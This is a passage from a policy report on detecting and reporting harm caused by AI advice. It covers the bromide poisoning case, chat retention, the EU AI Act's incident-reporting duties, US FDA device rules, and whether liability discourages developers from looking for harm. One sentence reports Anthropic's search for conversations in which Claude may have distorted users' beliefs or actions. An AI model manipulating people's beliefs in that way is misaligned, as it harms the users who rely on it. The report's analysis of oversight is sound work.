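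Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop propose in *Position* that governments link data on AI use with data on incidents. National totals could show whether poisonings rose after a new model became popular, but not whether a particular conversation harmed someone. A developer would need each person's consent to link their medical records to their chats.

| Channel | Best at finding | Gives a rate? | Main gap |
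|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | Rare and unexpected harm | No | People report few cases, and only if they suspect the AI |
| Follow-up of a random sample | Common harm, including harm that users didn't connect with the advice | Yes | Rare harm, and harm that appears after the last contact |
| Outside records | Late and serious harm | Only if something shows who received the advice | Harm that never led to treatment or a ticket |

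A developer needs at least the first two. Reports can reveal a danger the developer hadn't thought to ask about, and follow-up can then measure how common it is.

### What a useful report contains

A report helps a developer fix a model only if someone can connect it to an advice record. The bromide case report is unusually thorough about the patient, but it lacks most of what that would require:

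| What the developer needs | In the bromide case |
|---|---|
| The advice, or its identifier | Missing; the doctors had only the patient's account |
| The date of the advice and the account used | About three months before admission; no account details |
| The model version | A guess between two versions |
| What the person asked, and why | The patient's aim, but not his words |
| What the person did | Replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months |
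| The harm, and when it began | Documented in detail by the hospital |
| Other possible causes | A very restrictive diet and several vitamin deficiencies |
| Someone who can answer questions | The treating doctors |

The patient could have supplied most of the missing items by opening his chat history, if he still had it. People delete chats, lose access to accounts or use modes that don't save anything. A family may not know the password of a relative who is unconscious or has died.

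The developer may not have a copy either. In 2025, OpenAI's policy was to erase deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. If the man had deleted his conversation on the day he started taking bromide, OpenAI would have erased it about two months before he reached hospital. AWS stores material for Claude Fable 5.2 for at most 30 days, which would cause the same problem, and a customer who chooses to store nothing has no record at all.

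Keeping every chat for years would solve this but greatly reduce users' privacy. That conflict arose in May 2025, when a US judge in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's obligation to keep saving new chats ended that September.

A developer could instead delete the text but keep the date, the model version and a hash of the answer. If the patient had saved a copy, the hash could confirm that nobody had altered it. The developer could also add a "report harm" button that preserves the conversation with the user's permission, and a form that doctors and relatives can use without an account. These measures wouldn't help a patient who had neither saved the chat nor reported the harm in time.

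### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act places most of its monitoring duties on companies involved with "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or law enforcement, or as safety components in certain products. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The main duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed some of them.

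| Article | Who | Duty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | Deployers | Monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell the provider about serious incidents | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| 72 | Providers | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life | 2 August 2026 |
| 73 | Providers | Report serious incidents to the authorities | 2 August 2026 |

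Articles 72 and 73 therefore formally apply in December 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, reports that the Omnibus brought their start date forward for AI in some regulated products. However, the Omnibus postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk until the later dates in the first row. It also exempts most systems that reach the market before those dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Judging by the dates, the two articles probably have little practical effect yet, but a provider should get legal advice before relying on this inference.

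Once the duties take full effect, a provider will generally have 15 days to report a serious incident after it or the deployer becomes aware of it. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives shorter limits of 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry.

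Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), harm can count even when a person carries out the advice. One of its examples is an AI system that misreads a scan and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. A hospital stay is enough to make the harm serious. The draft would give deployers 24 hours to tell the provider, and if the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. It also treats changes to log files as alterations that could hinder an investigation. But it excludes incidents caused by unexpected use or user error, and this exclusion could become a common defence when someone modifies advice. The Commission had not published the final version when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* appeared in summer 2026.

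Even in full force, Articles 26 and 73 probably wouldn't have covered the bromide case. A general chatbot doesn't become a high-risk system when someone asks it about salt. The man wasn't a deployer, because the Act excludes personal use, and neither was the hospital that treated him, so nobody who knew about the harm would have had to tell OpenAI. The orders database outage wouldn't be covered either, because it lasted only forty minutes and did no permanent damage. For AI that is itself a medical device, Article 73 covers only violations of fundamental rights, and the EU's separate device rules cover injuries.

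Article 55 of the Act is more relevant to general chatbots. Since August 2025, it has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. Which incidents this covers is less clear. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. Providers also can't report incidents they haven't heard about.

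### What the United States requires

US rules on medical device reporting are older and more specific. A manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. A hospital must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer, within 10 working days. Patients and individual doctors can report if they choose.

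These duties apply only to devices, and much advice software is not legally a device. In 2016 Congress excluded decision support software for health professionals if it meets certain conditions, including that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and that the software does not analyse medical images. In January 2026, the FDA issued guidance that relaxed its approach to some software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

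The metformin service might qualify for the exclusion if it shows the doctor the blood test and the guideline behind its advice. Its developer would then have no duty under these rules to report harm to a patient from a wrong dose. If the doctor couldn't review how a model reached its recommendation, the service would be more likely to count as a device. By contrast, the feedback clause in US certification covers fixed rules but not AI models.

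The exclusion doesn't cover advice to patients, but a general chatbot may still not count as a device, because that depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. OpenAI says its services aren't intended for diagnosis or treatment, which could support an argument that the reporting rules don't apply to ChatGPT. But the FDA can also consider how a company advertises its product, so a disclaimer may not be enough.

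In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use and detect when it declines. The request created no new duties and concerned only devices.

### Do developers prefer not to know?

Under both Article 73 and the US device rules, the reporting deadline starts when someone becomes aware of the harm. Evidence that a company knew about a danger can also help people who sue it. Critics therefore argue that liability gives developers a reason not to look for harm.

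One lawsuit shows why a company might worry about monitoring conversations for harm. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI after finding months of ChatGPT conversations on his phone. According to their complaint, OpenAI's own monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. If it hadn't monitored the messages, the family wouldn't have had that figure to use against it. But the lawsuit also made public that a developer's systems may detect danger signs without anyone intervening, which outsiders could hardly have learned any other way.

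Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of incident information among the problems that affect every kind of AI monitoring. Possible causes include fear of lawsuits, privacy rules, cost and the lack of anywhere to send a report.

There is also evidence that developers do look for harm. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the European authorities about an incident that the AI Act may not have required it to report. In October 2025, two months after the Raine family sued, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Anthropic also published figures from its search for conversations in which Claude might have distorted someone's beliefs or actions, and a plaintiff could quote either company's figures.

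However, those two studies measured what people wrote in chats, not what happened to them afterwards. For example, OpenAI counted signs of suicidal planning rather than suicide attempts. The studies show that developers will look for danger in records they already hold, but not that they will pay to discover harm elsewhere. A developer may avoid that work because it fears what it would find or because the work is expensive and intrusive, and its behaviour would look the same in both cases.

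Ignorance is also a weaker defence than the critics' argument assumes. US courts often ask whether a manufacturer should have known about a danger, not only whether it did. The EU's new product liability directive covers software and is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets a court presume that a product was defective if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. The presumption applies less clearly to a company that never collected the evidence, because that company would have nothing to disclose.

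Regulators can make reporting less risky. The European Commission's template for incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. US device rules contain a similar protection. American aviation goes further. Pilots can send confidential reports to NASA instead of the aviation regulator, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. A similar system for AI would encourage people to report harm they already know about. To make developers look for harm, a regulator would have to require them to follow up a minimum number of cases, so that a company couldn't avoid the duty by remaining unaware.
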